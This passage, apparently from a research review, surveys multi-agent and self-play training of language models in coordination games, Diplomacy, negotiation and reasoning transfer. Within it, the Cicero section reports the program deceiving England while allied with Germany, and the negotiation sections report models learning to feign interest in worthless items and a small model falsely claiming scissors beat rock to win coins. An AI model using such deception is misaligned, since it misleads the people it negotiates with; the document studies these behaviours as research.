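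Two language models can fail to coordinate even when both understand the labels in a game. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) used a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. The team gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a light, which doesn't affect the score, or lose 5 points by removing a wall so that Bob can see the animal. Without a code agreed in advance, removing the wall is the better choice, because it guarantees a net 5 points. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro turned the light on to mean "cat" and GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog", each treating its own code as the natural one. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75 per cent of the time, but only about 5 per cent when told in the prompt that its partner was an identical model. These models had not trained on the game by self-play,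 so a private code can also arise from a model's reasoning during play.

### Training with partners of different skill

Fictitious Co-Play prepares an agent for strangers by training it with many different partners. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) first trained 32 Overcooked agents separately by self-play, so that they developed different habits. They saved each agent before training, when it reached half its final score, and at the end, which gave them 96 partners ranging from untrained to expert. They then trained a new agent to do well with all of them, keeping the partners fixed so that the new agent had to adapt.

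Including half-trained and untrained partners in training made a large difference. With a simulated person, the new agent's team delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 when the agent had trained only with fully trained partners. With a partner that moved at random, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0. Expert partners rarely stand in the way or put down the wrong item, so an agent trained only with them doesn't learn how to respond to these mistakes.

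In a study with 114 people, teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent scored higher than teams with agents trained by self-play, within a population, or with a model of a person. People also preferred it to each of the others. This supports the alternative explanation of the earlier Overcooked results, since training with varied partners worked without any human data. But the human model had learned from at most five recorded games per kitchen, so a better model might have narrowed the gap. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports similar success with another method for varying partners. In one kitchen, with 25 people, its agent scored higher on average than an expert human partner.

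Training partners can differ in skill and still all have the same goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who wants to cook only tomato soup, although onion soup is the best strategy. A Fictitious Co-Play agent adds onions to the tomatoes anyway, which makes the soup worthless. Every partner it trained with had learned to maximise the game's score, so none had such a preference. The paper proposes including partners with other preferences, but developers first have to think of those preferences.

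Training with varied partners does not always bring a clear gain. In *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, LeRoy and Kolb (2025) used a game in which observers spot moving targets and drones chase them. Some agents learned alongside the same teammates throughout, each with its own network. Others trained with teammates that switched between three learning algorithms. With a new teammate trained by a fourth algorithm, the agents with varied partners averaged 174.5 points (standard deviation 180.3) and the others averaged 129.4 (standard deviation 153.7). Because the standard deviations overlapped, LeRoy and Kolb concluded that the difference was not significant.

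Overlapping standard deviations do not settle whether the difference is significant, because that depends on the number of games. If the games were independent, about 106 per method would make a difference of this size significant at the 5 per cent level. More importantly, the agents trained without varied partners scored slightly higher with the stranger (129.4 points) than with their usual teammates (125.1), so there was no cross-play problem in this test for varied training to solve. The experiment also included no human partners.

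### Diplomacy and piKL

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. Since units of equal strength block each other, players need support from others to advance. Any two players can gain by helping each other, but only one can win outright, so allies always have mixed motives.

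Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play without human data. It was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, but in the seven-player game without messages it did badly among agents that had learned from human games. DORA and the other agents had learned different expectations about who helps whom. This is the same failure as with the levers, and in Diplomacy a misunderstanding can make a player lose an ally.

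Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2022) addressed it with piKL, which they introduced in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. A network first learns from human games how likely people are to make each move. Before each turn, the program simulates all the players repeatedly adjusting their plans to one another. A player's probability of choosing move $a$ is proportional to

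$$\tau(a)\,\exp\big(Q(a)/\lambda\big)$$

where $\tau(a)$ is the probability that a person would choose $a$, and $Q(a)$ is the move's average value against the other players' simulated plans. The number $\lambda$ sets how closely play stays to human habits. Suppose people in some position support an ally 70 per cent of the time and attack the ally 30 per cent, and the program values support at 0.5 and attack at 0.6. With $\lambda=1$, it attacks 32 per cent of the time. With $\lambda=0.1$ it attacks 54 per cent of the time, and with $\lambda=0.01$ almost always.

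The formula has the same effect as the KL penalty in language-model training, with human play as the reference policy. The program also applies it to the other players, modeling them roughly as people who avoid obvious mistakes. In Diplomacy without messages, piKL predicted human moves about as well as pure imitation and played much better. Bakhtin and colleagues later combined the idea with self-play training in an agent called Diplodocus. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third by Elo rating.

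### Cicero

The full game of Diplomacy lets players negotiate in private between turns. Meta's Diplomacy team (2022) described a program for it, Cicero, in *Human-Level Play in the Game of Diplomacy by Combining Language Models with Strategic Reasoning*. Cicero chooses its messages and moves as follows:

1. A network trained on human games predicts every player's moves from the board and the conversation so far.
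2. A version of piKL adjusts these predictions for what each player stands to gain, and chooses Cicero's own move.
3. A language model writes a message that fits Cicero's planned move and the move it expects from the recipient.
4. Filters discard messages that contradict the plan, make no sense on the board or would give away too much.

The second step protects Cicero from manipulation. A program that only imitated people might leave a city because another player thanked it for agreeing to leave, since people who receive such a message have usually agreed. Self-play trained only Cicero's planning. The language model learned by imitating human players' messages, so self-play did not make its language less like theirs.

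Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league with 82 people, who did not know that one player was a program. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, more than twice its opponents' 12.4 per cent, and it ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than one game. These scores do not show how much its messages to other players contributed. Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran two dozen further games between people and Cicero. Cicero usually outplayed the people but was worse at persuasion and deception, which suggests that it won mainly through tactics.

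Cicero's developers tried to make it honest by linking its messages to its real plans and training the language model on messages that seemed truthful. In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues dispute that this worked. In one example, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to attack England through the North Sea. It then promised England that it would help defend the North Sea, and told Germany that England believed the promise. A change of plan cannot explain this, because the agreement with Germany came first. In other cases, Cicero may have meant a promise when it made it and then found a better move, since it kept replanning during the conversation. Its planning related messages only to the current turn's moves and ignored how a broken promise would affect later trust.

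## Experiments with negotiation between language models

Self-play trained Cicero's planning but not its messages. Other researchers have used negotiation outcomes to train the messages too, mostly in small bargaining games where a program can compute the score.

### Deal or No Deal

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) presents one such game. Two players divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls). Each player has private values for the items, and the whole collection is worth 10 points to each player. They exchange messages in ordinary English, then separately record who gets what. If the records match, each player scores the value of the items they get; otherwise both score zero.

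Suppose Alice and Bob have these values:

| | Number of items | Value of each to Alice | Value of each to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Hats | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Balls | 3 | 2 | 0 |

If Alice takes the book, one hat and one ball, she scores 6 and Bob scores 3. If she then trades her hat for his two balls, she scores 10 and he scores 6. The second deal is Pareto optimal, meaning that neither player could score more without the other scoring less. The players compete only for the book, which is worth 4 points to both. If both claim it, neither scores any points.

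The game therefore rewards players for finding out what the other player wants and for winning the items that both want. It also gives them a reason to hide how much each item is worth to them. If Alice admits that the hats are worthless to her, she can't ask for much in return for giving them up.

### The first trained negotiators

Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 negotiations between people and trained a small neural network to imitate them. It wrote fluent messages but compromised too readily. They then improved it with reinforcement learning, using its score in each negotiation as the reward. Its partner was a fixed copy of the imitation model, because when the researchers updated both sides, the messages drifted away from human language. They also added one round of imitation training after every four reinforcement learning updates, which serves the same purpose as the KL penalty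 in later work.

A third version also planned ahead. Before each turn, it wrote ten possible messages, simulated five continuations of the conversation after each, and sent the message with the best average result.

| | Score against the imitation model | Score with people | Negotiations with people that ended in a deal | Score with people when there was a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
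| With reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| With reinforcement learning and planning | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

Training raised the model's score against the imitation model by 1.7 points, but its average score with people fell slightly. The trained model got somewhat better terms when it reached a deal, but it reached fewer deals, likely because it had trained against a partner that gave in more easily than people did.

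Lewis and colleagues also found conversations in which a model asked for an item worth nothing to it, then gave the item up as a concession. In the example above, Alice would ask for the hats and then offer to trade them for the book. Nobody had programmed this tactic. The reward depended only on the final division, so a misleading message that led to a better division earned a higher reward than an honest message that led to a worse one.

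### Private codes

Lewis and colleagues first trained their models on human conversations. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) studied agents that had never seen human text and communicated in symbols that had no meaning at the start. One agent saw an object that had one of four colours, one of four shapes and one of four styles. The other had to find out two of these properties, such as colour and shape, by asking two questions. Both earned a reward if the second agent's answer was right.

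The agents earned nearly perfect rewards in training without developing anything like questions and answers. Each agent had 64 symbols, and the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and used a pair of symbols as a code name for each object. For example, "14, 31" meant a filled red triangle. The code had no names for objects missing from training, so the agents succeeded on only 25.6 per cent of those.

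Smaller vocabularies alone did not produce a readable language. With three symbols for questions and 12 for answers, the meaning of a symbol in the second answer still depended on the first. The agents gave each symbol a consistent meaning only when the researchers cut the answering agent's vocabulary to four symbols and erased its memory between questions. It then had to answer each question separately, so one symbol came to mean "what colour?" and another always meant "blue" in reply. A shared reward leads agents to exchange messages that are useful to them, but it gives them no reason to use words as people do.

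### Ten rounds of self-play with GPT-3.5

A large language model already knows English, so it may need less protection from drift. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) tested this by training GPT-3.5 on Deal or No Deal without any examples of human play. They also changed the reward to make the game more or less competitive. If a player's own items are worth $X$ and the other player's items are worth $Y$ to that other player, the first player's reward is

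$$R=X+\lambda Y$$

With $\lambda=0$, this is the original game, which Liao and colleagues call semi-competitive. With $\lambda=1$, both players receive the total, so the game is cooperative. With $\lambda=-1$, the game is strictly competitive, or zero-sum. If Alice gets the book and the balls in the example above, the rewards are 10 and 6 in the original game, 16 each in the cooperative game, and 4 and −4 in the strictly competitive one.

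Each round of training had three steps:

1. Two copies of the model played 500 games.
2. The researchers kept the dialogues in which a player scored above that round's average.
3. They fine-tuned the model to imitate those dialogues, and the result played the next round.

They repeated this for ten rounds. They also paid people by the point to play against models from different stages of training, and collected 1,175 dialogues.

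| Average score | Copies, before | Copies, after | People, before | People, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-competitive | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Cooperative | 0.7 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 11.6 |

The cooperative score with people was much higher at the start because people helped the model, for example by telling it what to propose. That score peaked at 11.6 and began to fall before the tenth round.

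The gains carried over to people, unlike those of the self-play agents in Overcooked and Hanabi. The messages remained understandable, although the semi-competitive dialogues became shorter and used a smaller vocabulary. Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for private habits to develop, or that a model trained on text from many people behaves somewhat like a population.

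### More deals, but not better ones

Two copies of the starting model reached a valid deal in only 6.8 per cent of games. They often failed because they invented items or submitted proposals that contradicted what they had just agreed. The average semi-competitive score was therefore 0.4. Scores are whole numbers, so any score above zero was above average, and the first round of selection kept every dialogue in which a player scored anything, even on bad terms.

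Liao and colleagues measured how much of the later improvement came from reaching more deals. They computed the correlation between a model's number of completed training rounds and its semi-competitive scores, first for all games and then only for games that ended in a deal. A correlation of 1 would mean that scores rose linearly with training, and 0 would mean no linear relation.

| | All games | Only games with a deal |
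|---|---|---|
| Against copies | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| With people | 0.29 | −0.04 |

Models with more training scored higher against people, but they did not get better terms in the deals they reached. Their bargaining improved somewhat against copies of themselves, but this improvement did not carry over to negotiations with people.

The rates of Pareto-optimal outcomes support the same conclusion. In semi-competitive games with people, the share that ended in a deal rose from 13.3 to 76.5 per cent after training, and the share that ended in a Pareto-optimal deal rose from 8.9 to 49.0 per cent. Dividing the second share by the first shows that about 67 per cent of deals were Pareto optimal before training and 64 per cent after. In the cooperative game, the same calculation gives a rise from 50 to 59 per cent, so the model may have learned a little about finding good divisions there.

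These comparisons could hide some improvement in bargaining. The few deals that the untrained model completed may have been unusually easy, or its human partners may have been mostly responsible for them, whereas the later deals include harder cases. But a separate test also suggests that the model mainly learned to play the game properly. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on 300 of Lewis and colleagues' human dialogues, with no self-play, gave an average score of 4.8 with people, almost the same as ten rounds of self-play. Two rounds of self-play after this fine-tuning raised the score to 5.7.

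Self-play also made the model more accurate. Liao and colleagues had GPT-4 check messages for false statements about values, impossible proposals and proposals that broke an agreement. In semi-competitive games, the share of messages with one of these faults fell from 27 to 6 per cent. Self-play therefore does not always produce the feigned interest that Lewis and colleagues reported, though a model that rarely misstates its values may just be a less developed bargainer.

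### Strict competition

Self-play failed in the strictly competitive version of the game, even though its theoretical guarantees are strongest there. The model reached more deals with copies of itself but did not improve against GPT-4. In preliminary tests with people, about 95 per cent of games ended without a deal.

The model had learned to write down the items that the other player should receive instead of its own. This works between two copies of the model, because their proposals still add up to the full collection, but it produces clashing proposals with anyone else. It is a private convention like the colour codes in Hanabi, although it arose in a competitive game. Few early games ended in a deal, so there were few dialogues to learn from, and a mistake that happened to work in those could spread. The researchers had also relaxed the selection rule to keep some deals with a score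 of zero, because too few games had positive scores.

The result doesn't contradict the theory, because the proofs don't cover ten rounds of imitating selected dialogues. The equilibrium of this game is also of little practical use, because the zero-sum reward that makes the guarantee available removes the reason to negotiate. A player who claims every item can never score below zero, since the proposals match only if the other player claims nothing. Both players can do this, so the value of the game is zero, and a pair that never makes a deal is playing perfectly.

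### Buying and selling with private limits

More recent experiments use stronger models and reinforcement learning. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had models haggle over a single item. The buyer has a private maximum price and the seller has a private minimum. If the buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept $60, a deal creates a surplus of $40. At a price of $70, the buyer gets 75 per cent of the surplus and the seller gets the rest. In about a third of cases, the seller's minimum is above the buyer's maximum, and the right outcome is no deal. The models can write anything in their messages, but they make binding offers through a separate command, so a program can compute the result without interpreting the text.

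The researchers trained the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, an openly available model. The models first learned to imitate negotiations that another model, DeepSeek-R1, had held with itself. The researchers then trained them with reinforcement learning against a fixed opponent, GPT-4.1. The reward combined points for following the rules of the exchange with the model's share of the surplus.

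When the larger model was selling to GPT-4.1 and a profitable deal was possible, imitation and reinforcement learning had opposite effects. Before either stage, the model closed 97 per cent of these deals and won 39 per cent of the surplus in each. After imitation, it won more than half the surplus but closed only 49 per cent of deals. Reinforcement learning then returned it to 99 per cent of deals and 40 per cent of the surplus. On most measures, the models finished both stages within two percentage points of where they had started.

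Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which gives the model no surplus points whether it walks away or accepts a price beyond its limit, so it gains nothing by refusing a bad deal. The smaller model's behaviour as a seller is consistent with this. When no profitable deal existed, it made an irrational deal with GPT-4.1 in 4 per cent of cases before training, 0.5 per cent after imitation and 4 per cent after reinforcement learning. With o3-mini, which it had not faced in training, the figure after reinforcement learning was 6.5 per cent.

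The larger model's return to quick deals as a seller also makes sense under this reward. Closing 99 per cent of deals for 40 per cent of the surplus captures about 40 per cent of the total available surplus, while closing 49 per cent would capture only about 33 per cent, even at the highest surplus share any seller reached after imitation in the breakdown by price.

The explanation does not account for the smaller model's results as a buyer. Imitation raised its share of the surplus from 22 to 41 per cent and its deal rate from 54 to 70 per cent. Reinforcement learning then cut its share to 20 per cent without raising the deal rate further. The resulting policy earns fewer surplus points than the imitation policy, so something else must have gone wrong in training, and a penalty for bad deals might not fix it.

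A tournament among five untrained models showed that better bargaining was possible in this setting. OpenAI's o3 did best as both buyer and seller. As a seller, it opened at about three times its minimum price, then made large concessions, and it won 77 per cent of the surplus while closing 96 per cent of possible deals. Among buyers, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest and had the lowest surplus share and deal rate. None of these negotiations involved people, who might walk away from such a high opening price.

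### Greed and reciprocity

In a mixed-motive game, self-play can make models better at pursuing their own reward and leave all of them worse off. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) shows this in three games, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma with neutral names for the moves. The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. In each round, two players divide ten coins. Each player has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both claim a number of coins at the same time. If the claims add up to more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them.

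The best joint plan is to reveal the hands honestly and give all ten coins to the winner. This is worth 100 points, or 50 per player on average, and the players take turns benefiting over many rounds. But each player is tempted to claim all ten coins, whatever the hands. If both do so, each gets five coins and they average 27.5 points.

Ordinary reinforcement learning in self-play led every model tested to the greedy outcome in all three games. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and some began by cooperating more. In Trust-and-Split, the trained models told each other the truth about their hands but still claimed everything, so honest messages were not a sign of cooperation.

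Rewarding each player for the total score, as in Liao and colleagues' cooperative game, works only when both players cooperate. Models trained this way averaged 49.9 points when playing each other. Against greedy models, they averaged 17.5 points, while the greedy models averaged 50.6.

Piche and colleagues used a method called Advantage Alignment to teach reciprocity instead. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the average for that situation. Ordinary training reinforces an action in proportion to the player's own advantage. Advantage Alignment replaces this with

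$$A^1_t+\beta\gamma A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k$$

where $A^1$ and $A^2$ are the two players' advantages, $\gamma$ gives recent rounds more weight, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the added term. The sum measures how well things have recently gone for the learner. Suppose an action costs the learner 1 point of advantage and gives its partner 3, with $\beta=\gamma=1$. If the learner's past advantages add up to 2, the total is $-1+3\times2=5$, and training reinforces the generous action. If they add up to −2, the total is −7, and training discourages it. The learner becomes generous after good treatment and stingy after bad.

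In Trust-and-Split, models trained this way averaged 41.6 points with each other. They lost only slightly to greedy models, averaging 26.2 points to 30.0. They outscored unconditional cooperators 44.9 to 37.1, so they were not entirely fair.

In another test, which resembles the attack on KataGo, Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to use little reasoning. The small model learned to exploit the larger one, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock and that it therefore deserved the coins. When they trained a new model against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, it learned to cooperate because greedy play no longer worked.

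The researchers also tested the method with parts removed. In one of the other games, average scores fell from 111 to 83 without training against a stored set of past versions. But when they kept the stored versions and removed the added term, the players became greedy in every run, because training against a population helps prevent cycles but doesn't change each player's incentives.

The method is still unreliable. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with another model, Olmo3, failed, with garbled output after about 400 training steps. The method also needs access to the other player's rewards during training, though not afterwards. All the games had two players, and none of the tests included people.

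### Knowing what the other side wants

A good negotiator uses knowledge of the other side to give up terms that matter little to them in return for terms that matter more. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do this without special training. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated the sale of a car with ten terms, including price, colour, warranty and delivery date. In some negotiations, the researchers gave one or both sides a ranked list of the other's preferences. They scored each side's result from 0, the worst deal it would accept, to 1, its ideal deal.

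Telling the seller what the buyer wanted raised the buyer's average score from 0.650 to 0.719, while the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402. With 100 negotiations per condition, the buyer's gain is more than three standard errors, but the seller's loss is less than two and could be due to chance. Telling only the buyer about the seller's preferences made almost no difference.

In their written reasoning, the models usually identified the other side's priorities correctly. This is not surprising when the prompt listed them, but models without the list also did better than chance. Sellers used this knowledge poorly. They tended to move their offers towards what they thought the buyer wanted, and gained little or nothing on their own main priorities in return. When the two sides wanted different options, such as different car models or interiors, buyers got their choice in 63 to 91 per cent of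 cases, and sellers did not get a noticeably higher price in return. The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

The researchers then made both sides name something to give and something to ask for before every offer. When both sides knew each other's preferences, this step raised the share of failed negotiations from 13 to 20 per cent and brought the deals no closer to Pareto optimality. A trade could look sensible on its own but conflict with the other side's next proposal.

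Cosentino and colleagues suggest that progress will need training on whole negotiations rather than single replies. But Bergemann and colleagues already used reinforcement learning that rewarded the result of the whole negotiation, and it mostly undid the improvement in deal terms from imitation.

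## Experiments on transfer from games to reasoning tasks

The negotiation experiments mostly tested models on the games they had trained on. A program can score a game without a judge and run as many episodes as training needs, so developers would have more reason to train models on games if the skill carried over to other tasks. Several teams have tested for such transfer by training models on games and then giving them mathematics, science and logic questions.

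### Adversarial Taboo

*Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses a two-player word game called Adversarial Taboo. The attacker sees a target word, such as "conversation", and tries to get the defender to say it unknowingly, but may not say it first. The defender tries to work out the word and can announce a guess at any time, winning if it is correct and losing if it is wrong. If nobody has won by the turn limit, the game is a tie.

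The researchers trained two open models, LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan-2-13B. Neither followed the rules reliably, so both first imitated the winning side in games that GPT-4 had played against itself. Each model then went through three rounds of self-play, with target words from a list of the 50,000 most common English words. Training reinforced only what the winner wrote, because penalising the loser's messages made training unstable and damaged the model's general language ability. The researchers also protected that ability with a KL penalty and by mixing in Alpaca, a set of 52,000 ordinary instructions with answers.

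| Average on eight benchmarks | LLaMA-2-7B | Baichuan-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.17 | 54.21 |
| After imitating GPT-4's games | 50.22 | 55.45 |
| After imitation and Alpaca, without self-play | 51.20 | 55.80 |
| After imitation and three rounds of self-play with Alpaca | 52.58 | 56.75 |

The third row is the fairest comparison for the last row because both include the Alpaca data. By that comparison, self-play accounts for 1.38 of LLaMA's 3.41 points of improvement and 0.95 of Baichuan's 2.54, about two-fifths in each case.

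LLaMA scored lower after self-play on two cooperative guessing games, 20 Questions and Guess My City, than it did before. Cheng and colleagues see this as evidence that competition matters. But they also think Guess My City probably did poorly because it covers far fewer topics than Adversarial Taboo, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of competition.

### One model playing both sides

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to play both sides of three games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (which uses only three cards), and a simple negotiation in which players trade five resources that each player values differently. The reward in every game is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, so even in the negotiation, a trade is rewarded only if it helps one side beat the other.

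On each turn the model writes out its reasoning, called a reasoning trace, and then its move. Training keeps a running average of the reward for each game $G$ and each seat $p$, called a baseline, and compares every new result with it:

$$b_{G,p}\leftarrow\alpha\,b_{G,p}+(1-\alpha)\,R_p(\tau),\qquad A_{G,p}(\tau)=R_p(\tau)-b_{G,p}$$

Here $R_p(\tau)$ is the reward for seat $p$ in episode $\tau$, and $\alpha$ is 0.95, so each result moves the baseline 5 per cent of the way towards itself. The difference $A_{G,p}$ is the advantage. The policy gradient, which is the direction in which training changes the network's weights, is

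$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{p\in\{0,1\}}\ \sum_{t\in T_p}A_{G,p}(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big(y_t^{(p)}\mid s_t,p,G\big)\Big]$$

where $T_p$ is the set of turns that belong to seat $p$, $s_t$ is the situation and $y_t^{(p)}$ is everything the model wrote on that turn. A positive advantage makes all of that text more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

The two seats need separate baselines because their chances of winning differ. By the end of training, the first player won 62.4 per cent of self-play games. In a game with that split and no draws, the baselines would settle near 0.25 and −0.25, so a win would have an advantage of about 0.75 in the first seat and 1.25 in the second, where winning is harder. A single baseline for both seats would stay near zero because the two players' rewards sum to zero. Training would then tend to reinforce whatever the first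 player wrote, simply because that player wins more often.

### The collapse of reasoning traces

Without the separate baselines, the model's reasoning traces shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing within 100 to 200 training steps, until it wrote only a move, such as "bet". Its mathematics score fell from 35 to 12 per cent.

Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to noisy updates. The advantage applies to every token a player writes, so a loss caused mainly by being assigned a weaker role also makes sound reasoning less likely. Without baselines, the size of the updates jumped erratically and then fell to nearly zero, after which the model barely changed. The researchers also used no KL penalty, which would have pulled the model back towards its original way of writing.

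This explains the instability better than it explains why the model stopped reasoning rather than failing in some other way. Self-play may be part of the reason. If both copies stop reasoning, each still wins about half its games, so the score gives little sign of the problem.

### Benchmark results

Liu and colleagues tested the trained models on six mathematics benchmarks, a set of graduate-level science questions and a broad test of academic knowledge. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 winning games that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, had played against itself.

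| Average on eight benchmarks | Before | Imitating expert games | Self-play on three games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The result for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model held up across three runs with different random seeds. Self-play averaged 44.5 and imitation 39.6, each plus or minus about half a point.

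Tic-tac-toe contains no algebra, so the necessary mathematics must already have been in the model. The three base models, which had no instruction training, gained the most, at 8 to 10.5 points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, gained 2 points. The DeepSeek model, a distilled reasoning model trained on a stronger model's worked solutions, gained 1.4. This pattern suggests that self-play partly taught the base models to use what they had already learned, for example by finishing a line of reasoning and stating a clear answer.

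The games themselves provide similar evidence. At the start of training, the 4-billion-parameter model's games lasted an average of 1.69 moves. A complete game of tic-tac-toe takes at least five and a hand of Kuhn poker at least two, so many of these games probably ended with an invalid move. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the untrained model won 17.5 per cent of tic-tac-toe games, while a program that moved at random won 24.5 per cent. After 128 training steps, games lasted 7.63 moves on average, and the model wrote about 1,600 tokens of reasoning per move instead of 4,100. Liao and colleagues found something similar in Deal or No Deal, where much of the improvement came from learning to play properly.

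Imitation alone produced 5.7 of the 10.5 points that the 4-billion-parameter model gained from self-play. This gain may have come from learning the answer format or the larger model's way of reasoning. Imitating 52,000 games gave the same average as imitating 25,000, so self-play added something that imitation did not, at least in this model.

Training the same base model directly on 12,000 mathematics problems raised its average to 46.0, only 1.5 points higher than training on the games did. Training on the games first and the problems second gave 46.5, and this small gain suggests that the two kinds of training teach similar things. The reverse order gave about 48, so the overlap is not complete.

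### Random and fixed opponents

Some base models improve at mathematics even when trained with random rewards, because reinforcement learning can strengthen useful habits they already have. To address the concern that this effect explains the gains from self-play, Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training against other opponents. Training collapsed against an opponent that moved at random, even though the learner still received rewards. Training against a fixed language model worked at first and then stalled. They concluded that the gains depend on an opponent that improves along with the learner.

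The runs against fixed opponents are better evidence that learning the format and rules was not enough to raise the model's average score on reasoning tasks. When the 4-billion-parameter model trained only on Kuhn poker, self-play raised its average from 34.0 to 43.4. Training against Mistral Small 3 lowered it to 29.6, and training against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite lowered it to 33.4. Yet the model trained against Gemini was winning 62.5 per cent of the time near the end of training, so it must have learned to make valid moves.

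The averages hide a difference between the tests, however:

| Training on Kuhn poker | Average on six mathematics tests | Average on two multiple-choice tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4 | 38.9 |
| Against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 29.4 | 45.4 |
| Self-play | 42.0 | 47.4 |

On the multiple-choice tests, training against the fixed opponent produced about three-quarters of the gain from self-play. Self-play's advantage was mostly in mathematics and may also depend on the game, since an experiment with a conversational hidden-role game suggests that fixed opponents work better there.

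### Patterns labelled by another model

Liu and colleagues propose that the model learned ways of thinking from the games and then used them in mathematics. They had GPT-4.1 look for recurring patterns in 290 games of Kuhn poker and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems. Among those from late in training, it found case-by-case analysis in 72 per cent of the games and 71 per cent of the solutions, expected-value calculations in 78 and 28 per cent, and pattern recognition in 35 and 45 per cent.

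Similar percentages do not show that a habit moved from one domain to the other. Splitting a problem into cases is common in mathematics textbooks, so the model could have learned it in pretraining and used it more in both domains once it began reasoning in full. The researchers also built the conclusion into their instructions to GPT-4.1, asking which patterns appeared in both domains and adding "(These show transfer)". They checked a sample of the labels by hand, which helps establish that the patterns were present but not where they came from. A more direct test would be to label solutions from models trained by imitation or against a fixed opponent. If case-by-case analysis became just as common in those solutions, self-play could not be the reason for it.

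### Adding a cooperative game

All three SPIRAL games are zero-sum. In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on two zero-sum games, tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, and one cooperative game, a small version of the card game Hanabi. They started with Qwen3-4B, which, unlike its base version, had already been trained in reasoning.

Their method also compares results separately for each seat, but it assigns credit turn by turn. If $r_{k}$ is a player's reward on turn $k$, the advantage for that turn is

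$$A_k=\sum_{j\ge k}r_j-\bar R_p$$

where $\bar R_p$ is the average of these sums for all turns played in seat $p$. A turn therefore gets credit only for rewards that come on that turn or later. Suppose a player's rewards over four turns are 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the average is 1. The sums are 2, 1, 1 and 0, so the advantages are 1, 0, 0 and −1. SPIRAL would give all four turns the same advantage.

Yuan and colleagues report that the trained model improved on harder games it had not practised, by 28.7 per cent in Leduc Hold'em and 22.9 per cent in a larger version of Hanabi. In the Hanabi test, the model played with copies of itself, so the score doesn't show whether it would cooperate well with other partners.

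The gains on reasoning tests were smaller. Working alone, the model trained on all three games averaged 62.79 on seven benchmarks, compared with 60.74 before training and 63.75 for a model trained with SPIRAL. Most of its gain came from AQUA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, where its score rose from 39.8 to 52.0. Its average on the other six benchmarks rose by 0.4 points. The untrained model scored 80.7 on AQUA when several copies debated each answer, so its low score when working alone probably had more to do with how it answered than with its ability to do the algebra.

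Yuan and colleagues were mainly interested in such groups of models. Without further training, they put the trained model into two existing systems, one in which copies debate an answer and one in which they divide up the work. Its average across all benchmarks rose by 3.5 per cent. The largest gain was 10 points, or three more correct answers out of 30, on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. In the debate system, the model trained only on tic-tac-toe averaged 75.01, compared with 72.45 for the untrained model. Debate is closer to conversation than a test taken alone, because the model has to respond to what other copies write, but the score still depends only on the final answer.

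### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the result

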